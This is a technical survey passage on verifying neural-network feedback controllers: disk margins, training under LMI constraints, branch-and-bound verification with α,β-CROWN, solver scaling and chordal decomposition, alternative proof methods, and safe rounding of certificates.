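Engineers often specify robustness as a margin at the plant's input. A gain margin is the factor by which the input can change before the loop becomes unstable. For example, the loop with u = −0.8 tanh(x) stays stable near zero for any constant factor between 0.25 and 2.75. A phase margin is how far the input can lag at a given frequency before the loop becomes unstable. US regulations for transport aircraft use such margins, according to Junnarkar and colleagues. However, a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when gain and phase both change slightly at once.

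A disk margin allows both to change together. It multiplies the input by a complex number

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), where |δ| < α

The loop has this disk margin if it remains stable for every such f. This is the symmetric version; a further parameter can shift the disk towards larger or smaller gains. The formula is an LFT in δ, with m₂₂ = 1, m₁₁ = ½ and m₁₂m₂₁ = 1, so the uncertain factor can go into its own block next to the activations.

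Junnarkar and colleagues require α = 0.353. The real values of f then range from 0.70 to 1.43, a gain margin of 3 dB in either direction, and the phase can change by 20°. At 10 rad/s, a lag of 20° corresponds to a delay of 35 milliseconds.

For a network, δ becomes an operator Δ that may be nonlinear and change over time, as long as its gain is below α. Δ satisfies the hard IQC in which an integral over time replaces the sum of α²v² − w². The training procedure is the same as for dissipativity. For a finished controller, the engineer can find the largest certified margin by repeating the LMI test with different values of α.

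### Training first and proving afterwards

The methods described so far repeatedly solve a semidefinite program during training. Calafiore and El Ghaoui instead train an implicit controller by gradient descent and accept it only if it passes a separate test afterward. If it fails, they train it further. They call this scheme a heuristic because no theorem guarantees that it will produce a certified controller.

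During training they enforce only well-posedness. A simple way to do so is to keep the absolute weights in each row of W from adding up to more than some limit below 1, which is a convex condition. The gradients come from differentiating the fixed-point equation η = φ(Wη + c). If D is the diagonal matrix of the activations' current slopes, a small change dc produces

dη = (I − DW)⁻¹ D dc

If a single active ReLU feeds its output back to its input with weight 0.5, its output changes by 2 for each unit change in c, because half of every change in the output is added back to the input.

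Their final test can also certify performance. It looks for a P such that

βV(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + xᵀQx + uᵀRu ≤ 0

whenever the activations satisfy their sector inequalities. Here Q and R are weights that the engineer chooses, and β discounts later costs. Multiplying the inequality by βᵏ and adding over all steps makes the V terms cancel in pairs, so the total discounted cost from x(0) is at most V(x(0)). For fixed weights this is again an LMI. The engineer then has a proven limit on the cost as well as a proof of stability.

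In April 2026, Junnarkar and colleagues removed the LMI from training. They train the controller and the storage function together on counterexamples. At each step, the program samples random states and disturbances and uses gradient descent to search for the points that most violate the dissipativity condition. The training loss penalizes these violations and rewards a larger region. When the search no longer finds violations, the program expands the box of states it examines.

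The storage function is a quadratic function multiplied by a neural factor that stays between 0.5 and 1.5 in the main experiment, so it is positive by construction, but its level sets need not be ellipsoids. Finding no counterexamples does not prove that the condition holds, so after training, a branch-and-bound program called α,β-CROWN verifies it over the whole region except a small ball around the equilibrium, where the strict inequality would fail.

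They applied the method to the pendulum and recurrent controller from the earlier comparison of the LMI test with branch and bound. In one experiment the goal was to bound the gain from a disturbance torque to the state by 100. In the other it was to prove stability with the same input error as before. The certified areas, in rad·rad/s, were:

| Method | Gain bound | Stability with input error |
|---|---|---|
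| LMI test of the initial controller | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Branch and bound, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| After training the storage function | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| After training the controller as well | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The certified area for the gain bound grew by a factor of 78 overall. Changing the verification method accounts for a factor of 51, while training the controller adds only 16% to the area already achieved by training the storage function. Because the LMI test is conservative, every method that projects onto an LMI may also reject many good controllers during training. The larger regions take longer to compute, with training and verification taking 32 minutes for the gain bound and 115 minutes for the input error.

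### Does the constraint make controllers timid?

A constraint on training can only lower the best achievable reward, so certified controllers might be slow or weak. Junnarkar and colleagues test this most directly, by training certified networks, certified linear controllers and unconstrained networks on the same reward.

In the dissipativity experiments, the first plant is a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle. The certified network has two internal states and 16 tanh units. The reward is −u²/200 per step, which penalizes only the torque u, so the unconstrained networks soon learn to output zero and let the pendulum fall. The certificate prevents the certified network from doing the same. Because the reward favours gentle control, this network stabilizes the pendulum more slowly than the certified linear controller but incurs a tenth of the torque penalty.

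The other plant is a cart with a flexible metal rod fixed on top, one metre long. The controller pushes the cart and measures the position of the rod's tip. The reward for each of 2,000 steps is exp(−|x|²) + exp(−u²), so the maximum is 4,000. With the disk margin of 0.353 as the constraint, Junnarkar and colleagues obtained these approximate rewards:

| Controller | Guarantee | Reward |
|---|---|---|
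| Feedforward network, two layers of 19 tanh units | none | 3,000 |
| Recurrent implicit network, 16 tanh units | none | 3,000 |
| Recurrent implicit network, 16 tanh units | disk margin | 2,250 |
| Linear controller | disk margin | 1,500 |

With the guarantee, the network earns a quarter less reward than without it, which is half the linear controller's loss. But part of this gap reflects how much the reward favours not pushing the cart. A controller that never pushes it earns 2,000 from the term exp(−u²), more than the certified linear controller earns in total. In the dissipativity experiments, which use the same cart and reward, the unconstrained networks did not stabilize the system. A reward for stabilizing the rod would give a better estimate of how much performance is lost to the guarantee.

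The dissipativity experiments on the cart require the gain from a disturbing force to the state to be at most 0.99. Again, the certified network received a much higher reward than the linear controller with the same guarantee, and came close to the unconstrained network of the same type. In a simulation from one starting state, the certified network used less force than the linear controller and converged in a similar time.

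Both sets of cart experiments train the controller on a model with a flexible rod but certify it on a simpler model with a rigid rod. In the dissipativity experiments, the certificate extends to the flexible rod because the rigid model includes an uncertain block large enough to cover it. In the disk margin experiments, Junnarkar and colleagues do not show that the flexible rod lies within the disk, so the margin is proven only for the rigid model.

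One variant replaces the projection with a penalty on violations of the matrix inequality, which avoids solving semidefinite programs during training. On the pendulum, it performed about as well as projection. On the cart, a penalty strong enough to produce certified controllers kept the weights close to those of the initial linear controller, and the reward was about a quarter of what projection achieved. Weaker penalties gave higher rewards, but the resulting controllers were not certified.

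Larger networks also did worse. On the pendulum, the average cost was 0.00 with 8 tanh units, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible cost. A 32-unit network can reproduce an 8-unit one if the extra units' weights are set to zero, so the certificate cannot be the direct cause of the higher cost. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the increase to unstable training. Each average comes from only three runs, and the cost of the standard 16-unit set-up varied between 0.02 and 0.05 across their comparisons.

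Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that a saturated neural control law outperforms linear control on one unstable plant with a single state and a hard input limit. Its discounted cost is strictly lower than that of every finite-order linear controller that respects the limit, including controllers with internal states.

The plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) with |u| ≤ 1 shows how the input limit can have this effect. Suppose the controller must respect the limit from every starting state up to 4. A linear controller's response is proportional to the starting state, so if it uses at most 1 unit of input from x = 4, it uses at most 0.2 from x = 0.8. The best such controller therefore reduces the state only from 0.8 to 0.76 in the first step. A network that clips 1.2x to ±1 and applies the negative of the result brings the state from 0.8 to zero in one step. The sum of x² over the trajectory from 0.8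 is 0.64 for the network and at least 3.0 for any linear controller that meets the requirement. From x = 4, the network applies the largest allowed input until the state is close to zero, so no controller can do better there either.

The advantage depends on a control input that levels off. On an unstable plant, the training methods that rely on the global sector [0, 1] exclude this kind of controller, while a local sector can certify it for starting states up to just below 5. The advantage also doesn't require learning, because a linear gain of −1.2 followed by an actuator that clips its input computes the same law. Calafiore and El Ghaoui note that no neural law can strictly outperform every nonlinear static controller.

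## How large a network can be analysed, and how do other verification methods compare?

For a plant with n states and a network with m neurons, the main LMI of the stability theorem has n + m rows. Its unknowns are the n(n + 1)/2 entries of P and one multiplier per neuron. With sector bounds alone, both numbers grow in proportion to the network. Tighter descriptions of the activations are much more expensive, because their filters add states and P has an entry for every pair of states. For a plant with two states:

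| | Two layers of 32 | Two layers of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows, sector bounds only | 66 | 514 |
| Unknowns, sector bounds only | 67 | 515 |
| Rows, with off-by-one constraint | 130 | 1,026 |
| Unknowns, with off-by-one constraint | 2,339 | 133,379 |

### How solver time grows

An interior-point solver usually takes a few dozen Newton steps. At each step it solves a linear system with one equation per unknown, and computing the system's coefficients involves multiplying matrices as large as the LMI. For two layers of 256 neurons with sector bounds only, a step takes roughly 10¹¹ operations, which a desktop processor completes in seconds.

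With the off-by-one constraint, the coefficients alone take up 142 GB of memory for the larger network, compared with 44 MB for a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The time to solve the system grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so each step takes about 185,000 times as long for the larger network.

The measured times come from much smaller networks. The LMI test that Junnarkar and colleagues ran on a controller with eight ReLUs took about two seconds, and Zhang and Xu's fastest condition took at most 0.32 seconds for networks with up to 32 units. Certified controllers have also stayed small. Yin and colleagues certified networks of 64 tanh units in 2020, and Zhang, Coulson and Xu still use the same pendulum network in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*.

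Memory can run out at much smaller problem sizes than one would expect from the counts. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, ran DeepSDP, the semidefinite program that encloses a network's outputs, on networks that predict the motion of a pole on a cart. DeepSDP sometimes failed with a matrix of only 484 rows, on a server with 692 GB of memory. Converting the problem to its dual form first often made solving it more than ten times faster. The speedup surprised them because the solver works on both forms at once.

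This is probably because of how the modelling software passes the LMI to the solver. If the software introduces a new unknown matrix and one equation for each of its entries, an LMI with 484 rows produces about 117,000 equations. The dual form has only one equation per multiplier. It is therefore worth trying both forms when an LMI seems too large.

### Splitting the matrix by layers

Many entries of the main LMI are zero in a deep network, because each neuron's sector inequality contains only its own output and the outputs of the previous layer, and the plant equation links the state to the last hidden layer. The nonzero blocks therefore form a ring that links x to w₁, w₁ to w₂, and so on to wₗ, which links back to x.

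Zeros of this kind can let a solver replace one large LMI with several small ones. For example, the matrix

[ 2, 1, 0 ; 1, 2, 1 ; 0, 1, 2 ]

is the sum of [ 2, 1 ; 1, 1 ], placed in the first two rows and columns, and [ 1, 1 ; 1, 2 ], placed in the last two. Both small matrices are positive definite, so the large one is too. Every positive semidefinite matrix splits like this if its pattern of nonzero entries is chordal, which means that any ring of four or more connected entries has a shortcut across it.

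With three or more hidden layers, the ring in the stability LMI has no chords, so we have to add some before we can split the LMI. We do this by treating certain zero blocks as nonzero. Connecting x to every layer adds the fewest entries, because x is short. The LMI then splits into smaller ones, each covering x and two neighbouring layers. With four states and eight layers of 64 units, the single matrix of 516 rows becomes seven matrices of 132 rows. If computation grows with the cube of the matrix size, it falls by a factor of about 8.

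A network with two layers of 256 neurons has the same total number of neurons, but there is nothing to split because x, w₁ and w₂ are already all connected. The pendulum and steering controllers also have two hidden layers. The off-by-one constraint also removes the zeros, because a full matrix P connects every filter state to every other.

Xue and colleagues prove that a split of this kind loses no accuracy for DeepSDP, although they route the shortcuts through the last hidden layer. A second split made the program faster still and lost no accuracy in their experiments. They report times for predictions up to 30 steps ahead, and a 30-step prediction amounts to a network with 120 hidden layers of 40 units. These runs bound a network's outputs for given inputs, which is a different problem from closed-loop stability. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial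 optimization* (2021) applies the same idea to image classifiers.

### Cheaper solvers and smaller networks

First-order solvers alternate between a linear step that takes little computation and a projection that sets the negative eigenvalues of a matrix to zero, without building a new linear system at every step. They need many more steps than an interior-point method and usually stop at a less accurate solution. One such solver, COSMO, also splits chordal matrices and merges overlapping blocks, according to *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022).

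Using fewer multipliers helps less. With one multiplier per layer, a network with two layers of 256 neurons leaves only five unknowns, but the matrix still has 514 rows and the proof is more likely to fail.

An engineer can also replace the controller with a smaller network. Drummond and colleagues compute the smaller network's weights with a semidefinite program that minimizes a bound on the largest difference between the two networks over a box of inputs. Pruning, which deletes the least important weights, gives no such bound. In the semidefinite program, the engineer chooses the number of neurons in advance and can require a feedforward structure. Without that requirement, the smaller network may be an implicit network.

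The program that reduces a network has to contain both the original and the reduced network. For a plant with two states, reducing 512 neurons to 64 involves a matrix with 579 rows, which is larger than the original stability LMI. The reduction is therefore worthwhile mainly when later analyses use filters or when the engineer plans many analyses.

A bounded difference between the two networks also does not prove that the original controller brings the state to zero. If the smaller network gives the loop x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k)) and the original network's output differs from the smaller one's by up to 0.01, the state may come to rest as far as 0.017 from zero. Deploying the smaller network and certifying it directly is simpler.

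### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even with a single neuron, as Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*. No known method is both exact and fast for every loop. The LMI test is fast but rejects some stable loops. Branch and bound rejects far fewer of them but can take a very long time.

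The leading program of the second kind is α,β-CROWN. Its developers explain it in a tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The user supplies a controller, a plant and a candidate Lyapunov function V, and writes the condition to prove as F(x) > 0 on a box of states. The program then works as follows:

1. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and stops if it finds one.
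2. It encloses each elementary operation in F between two linear functions. Substituting these backwards from the output to the input gives a linear lower bound on F over the whole box.
3. If the lowest value of this bound is positive, the box is finished. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

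In the earlier loop x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k)), with V = |x|, a positive state shrinks if 0.8 tanh(x) − 0.2x > 0. On the interval from 0.1 to 3.9, tanh lies above the straight line between its endpoints. Replacing tanh with this line gives a linear lower bound equal to 0.06 at the left end and 0.02 at the right end. The bound is positive throughout, so one step proves the condition on the whole interval. Plain intervals would combine the smallest tanh(x) with the largest x, and the resulting bound of −0.70 would not prove the condition.

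Branch and bound also handles the pair of ReLUs that implements u = −x, which the sector test rejects. Once the program splits the box at zero, each ReLU is linear on each half, so the linear bounds are exact.

The engineer still has to exclude a small region around the equilibrium. For continuous-time plants, Li and colleagues use two level sets of V and prove that every trajectory starting in the larger set enters the smaller one and stays there. If the smaller set fits inside an ellipsoid certified by the LMI test, this completes the proof that the trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

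### How long branch and bound takes

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions for continuous-time plants. They compared α,β-CROWN with dReal, an older solver for logical formulas over real numbers:

| Plant | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
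| Pendulum, larger torque limit | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, larger input limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | no result | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | – | 209,504 s |

Verification time rises from four seconds for two states to 21 hours for four. Verifying the quadrotor took 58 hours, and the proof covers only a thin shell around one level set. It shows that no trajectory leaves the set, but not that trajectories converge. For a quadrotor with 12 states, Li and colleagues simulated over a million trajectories, all of which converged, but had no formal proof.

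The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Cutting each side into ten pieces makes 100 boxes with two states and a million with six, while P in the LMI test grows only from 3 distinct entries to 21. Continuous time is harder still because the rate of change of V multiplies its gradient by the plant equations, and linear functions bound products poorly.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. The 2026 tutorial reports that a planar quadrotor controller trained with the verifier's bounds in the loss was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

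The most direct comparison with an LMI test is still the pendulum experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues. For the same controller and the same V, branch and bound certified a far larger area than the LMI test did. Branch and bound took 9 minutes for the gain bound and 21 minutes for stability with an input error.

They also estimated how much area branch and bound missed. For the gain bound, a search found no counterexamples within an area of 8.2 rad·rad/s, and branch and bound certified the same area, so it missed almost nothing for that V. After they trained the controller and a neural storage function, the search found no counterexamples within an area of 13.1 rad·rad/s, and branch and bound certified 12.5.

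The input error in this experiment has no memory, so they could write it as 0.25 times the command times an unknown number between −1 and 1. That number adds one dimension to the box. An error with memory, such as unmodelled actuator dynamics, cannot be described this way with a fixed number of variables. Junnarkar and colleagues leave IQCs, which can describe these errors, to future work. The α,β-CROWN tutorial does cover disturbances within known limits, and proves that the state remains in a level set of V despite them.

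### Exact descriptions of ReLU networks

Mixed-integer programming describes a ReLU exactly by adding a variable z that must be 0 or 1. If the pre-activation v lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the conditions are

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ hz, w ≤ v − l(1 − z)

The constraints force w = v when z = 1 and w = 0 when z = 0. A solver may have to consider both values of z for every unit, which makes 2⁶⁴ combinations for 64 units, although it can usually rule out most of them early.

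Detailleur and colleagues describe using these programs to compare the network with an existing controller that is known to tolerate input errors. If the largest difference between the two controllers is within that tolerance, the network also stabilizes the plant, so the method doesn't require a search for a Lyapunov function. The method suits networks trained to imitate a model predictive controller.

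Piecewise-affine methods work with the regions of the state space in which a ReLU network is an affine function. If the plant is linear, the closed loop is also affine in each region, and a Lyapunov function can have a separate formula for each region. One layer of 32 units creates up to 529 regions with two state variables and up to 41,449 with four. With 256 units and four state variables, the maximum is about 178 million.

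Sum-of-squares methods describe the plant and the network with polynomial equations and inequalities. They prove that V decreases by writing a suitable polynomial as a sum of squares. In the version that Detailleur and colleagues extend, V can depend on the outputs of the hidden units, so its level sets need not be ellipsoids. The plant must be polynomial, so the sine term in a pendulum model needs an approximation or bounds.

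ReLU fits this approach exactly, but tanh satisfies no polynomial equation. The engineer can enclose tanh in polynomial inequalities, which brings back some conservatism. Detailleur and colleagues instead propose new activation functions that have exact polynomial descriptions and resemble tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), but the controller must be trained with them.

The size of the program depends strongly on the degree of the polynomials. The program describes the loop at two successive steps, so a network like the pendulum controller contributes 134 variables. The LMI has 135 rows with quadratic polynomials but 9,180 with polynomials of degree four, unless the program exploits sparsity. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) applies a sum-of-squares test to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum.

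### Small-gain tests

The simplest test uses only the network's Lipschitz constant. The loop is stable if the network outputs zero at the equilibrium and the plant's gain from input to state times this constant is below 1, because a signal then shrinks each time it goes around the loop. The engineer can compute the constant without a model of the plant, so this test can handle much larger networks than a joint LMI can.

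This test ignores the sign of the feedback. The plant x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) has a gain of 10, since a constant input of 1 eventually produces a state of 10. The test therefore accepts only networks with a Lipschitz constant below 0.1. It rejects u = −0.8 tanh(x), although this controller makes the state converge faster than it would without control. The global sector test accepts this controller, because with P = 1 and λ = 1.44 the main LMI reduces to −0.19x² − 0.8w² < 0.

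An unstable plant has infinite gain, so the small-gain test cannot succeed on it directly. The engineer must first move a stabilizing linear gain from the network into the plant, as in the earlier split of tanh(x) into 0.602x and a remainder, and then bound the remainder.

### Using measurements instead of a plant model

Zhang, Coulson and Xu keep the quadratic constraints for the network but replace A and B with recorded data. For a plant with n states and p inputs, they record n + p steps. If the recorded pairs of state and input are linearly independent, every other pair is a weighted sum of them, and its next state is the same weighted sum of the recorded next states. The data therefore determine how V changes, without identifying A and B separately. The LMI has the same number of rows and unknowns as the one in the theorem of Yin and colleagues.

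When the data are noisy, many plants are consistent with them, and a slightly larger LMI proves stability for all of those plants. Zhang and colleagues tested the noise-free and noisy versions on the linearized pendulum with the network of 64 tanh units, using three recorded steps. Without noise, they certified an area of 1.76. With noise whose root-sum-square over the three steps was below 0.0007 in any direction, the area fell to 1.42. For the same network, Zhang and Xu certified 1.56 when the pendulum's length could vary by 2%.

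More data would normally reduce the effect of noise, but the theorem requires exactly n + p steps. Data from normal operation may also be unsuitable. Near the equilibrium, a tanh network is almost linear, so the input is almost a fixed linear combination of the states, which makes the recorded pairs nearly linearly dependent. The engineer may have to run a separate experiment with chosen inputs.

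### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in the plants they accept and in what makes them slow:

| Method | What it can prove | Plant | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFT with quadratic constraints | Stability and a region of attraction, including under errors with memory | Linear, plus bounded remainders | Number of neurons |
| Branch and bound with a learned V | A region of attraction, apart from a small set around the equilibrium | Almost any explicit formula | Number of states |
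| Mixed-integer programming | Exact bounds on a ReLU network | Linear or piecewise affine | ReLUs that can switch |
| Piecewise-affine analysis | Stability with a separate formula for V in each region | Linear or piecewise affine | Number of regions |
| Sum of squares | Stability and a region of attraction that need not be an ellipsoid | Polynomial | Neurons and polynomial degree |
| Small gain | Stability | Stable, possibly after a linear correction | Loss of sign information |
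| LMI from data | Stability for every plant that fits the data | Linear and unknown | Neurons and noise |

The LFT approach is strongest when the plant is nearly linear but the errors in its model have memory. It also finds V and the multipliers together in one convex problem, whereas branch and bound must be given a good candidate for V. Junnarkar and colleagues, for instance, start their training from a V that an LMI method produced. The LFT proof covers all future time, as does any proof based on a Lyapunov function, whereas reachability analysis by semidefinite programming covers only a fixed number of steps.

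LFT analysis works less well for strongly nonlinear plants, because wide sector bounds on the plant's nonlinearities can make the proof fail even when the network is small. For plants with known equations and two to four states, branch and bound is usually better if the engineer can wait minutes or hours.

A direct LMI test is impractical for controllers with camera inputs. A convolutional layer with eight channels on a 64 × 64 image has 32,768 units, so the matrix would have at least that many rows. There is also no useful sector bound for how an image changes with the state. Branch and bound can include a neural model of the camera in F, but the proof then holds only for images that the model reproduces.

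### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

A stability proof requires the exact matrix to be negative definite, but a solver returns rounded numbers that satisfy the LMI only within a tolerance. The small margin that Yin and colleagues add to the inequality helps, provided that it is larger than the error. A separate check can remove the dependence on the solver:

1. Take the returned P and multipliers as given, and replace any slightly negative multiplier with zero.
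2. Recompute the matrix from these values and the network's weights, using interval arithmetic, which rounds every result outwards.
3. Factor the matrix as LDLᵀ, where D is diagonal. If every entry of D is certainly negative, the matrix is negative definite.

The containment LMIs and the positive definiteness of P need the same check. If all these checks pass, the proof is valid no matter how inaccurate the solver was.

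For the one-neuron loop with a lower slope of 0.3 and λ = 1.6, the eigenvalues of the test matrix are −0.033 and −0.967. Both stay negative under any symmetric error with a norm below 0.033. Solutions that maximize the region of attraction usually have much smaller margins, because they lie near the boundary of the LMI's feasible set. Solving again with a slightly smaller region restores some margin, which matters most with first-order solvers because their errors are larger.

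The sector slopes also need safe rounding, down for α and up for β. At x = 3.32, tanh(x)/x is 0.3004, so α = 0.300 is safe, but α = 0.301 would make the sector inequality false at the end of the interval. The check should also use the weights exactly as the deployed controller stores them, since rounding them changes the network.

Bound propagation has rounding errors of its own unless the software rounds each bound outwards, and its tolerances can change what the proof means. An example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial verifies

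V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + 0.1 V(x(k)) < 10⁻⁶

instead of requiring the left side to be at most zero. This guarantees that V falls only while it is above 10⁻⁵, so the proof shows that the state approaches a small set around the equilibrium, but not that it reaches the equilibrium.
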